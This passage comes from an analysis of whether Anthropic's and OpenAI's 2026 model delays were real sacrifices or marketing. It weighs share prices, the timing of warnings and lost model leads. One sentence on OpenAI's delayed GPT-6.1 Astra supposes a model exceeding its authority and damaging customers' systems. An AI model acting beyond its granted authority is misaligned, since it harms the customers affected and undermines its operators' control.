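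Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, so investors did not obviously punish the announcement. But the shares had fallen the week before, and index funds had to buy them that day because a major index was adding the company. The rise therefore does not show that investors welcomed a delay or thought it would cost the company nothing.

Critics also see a pattern in the timing. The Next Web notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June, published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June and released Fable 5 on 9 June. Tech Trenches lists similar cases but admits that it cannot prove anyone planned them. Coincidences are likely for a company this busy. If Anthropic had a launch or a financing event in 20 different weeks of the year, a warning published in a random week would have a 38 per cent chance of coinciding with one. Warnings about a product's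 power can also advertise it, whether or not anyone intends them to.

### Whether the delays were costly

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. His best example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. He wrote in October that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also calls the six-week delay very substantial. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

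The claim about Mythos is plausible. Customers would have paid for a model that much better than its rivals, and competitors had four months to catch up. But the restricted launch impressed potential customers and governments, and Anthropic's staff could use the model throughout. Anthropic may also have had trouble serving it to everyone at once, in which case it gave up fewer sales than it seems. Internal forecasts of revenue with and without the delay would help settle this, but Anthropic has not published any.

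The case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is similar, since OpenAI lost a product launch while its rivals were free to continue. But OpenAI had less choice, and ordinary commercial caution might have led to the same decision. A model that exceeds its authority could have damaged customers' systems and exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had drawn Congress's attention.

Zvi Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes does not, and that outsiders cannot always tell when it had a choice. The evidence from 2026 supports this for both companies. They have delayed valuable models for weeks or months, which is more than a company would do if its warnings were only marketing. Neither has yet withheld a model for long after a rival released an equally capable one, when delay would do the company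 the most harm and the argument that someone else will build it anyway would be hardest to resist.
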